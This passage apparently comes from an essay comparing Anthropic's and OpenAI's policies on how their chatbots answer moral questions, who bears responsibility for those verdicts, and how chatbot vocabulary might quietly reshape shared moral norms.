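Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies on how their models should handle moral questions. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares Claude's position with that of a judge or a civil servant. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and if asked for its view, it may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic adds that this reticence is meant for questions on which reasonable people disagree and does not justify false balance. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its assistant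 to answer moral questions by setting out the relevant laws, social norms and arguments on each side. It made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, which the assistant should clearly call wrong.

These policies would often lead to similar answers. They differ more in whose judgments those answers express. Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold its values as its own, and wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic. It also says that it uses words like "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean, which does not settle the dispute between the advice and participatory accounts. OpenAI's instruction is closer to an editorial policy, and the resulting verdicts are easier to read as the company's.

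Anthropic's hope doesn't create a commitment. Claude's training may explain its refusal to help with the theft, whether or not Claude has adopted the norm as its own. But the hope makes it awkward to treat Claude as the company's spokesman, because if Claude judged that Anthropic had acted wrongly, that judgment would hardly be Anthropic's.

Keshet spreads responsibility more widely, among designers, deployers, users and institutions. That is reasonable, but when more parties share responsibility, each can more easily say that someone else is responsible.

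Chatbots can also change how people talk about right and wrong, regardless of who is answerable for their verdicts. Monti draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that people judge their own desires in a vocabulary they share with a community, using words such as "noble" and "vile". If chatbots supply a growing share of this vocabulary, the companies and governments that control them can influence how people understand what they want. Monti calls this "linguistic value capture" and counts it as a risk of domination, because those in control can adjust the vocabulary without answering to the people who adopt it.

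He doesn't measure this effect, and newspapers, schools and churches have long had a similar influence. But a congregation can argue with its priest, who may change his mind. Suppose the club's members all asked a chatbot about the missing £500 and then started calling it an "unauthorised reallocation". They would have begun to loosen their own norm against theft without anyone having proposed it.
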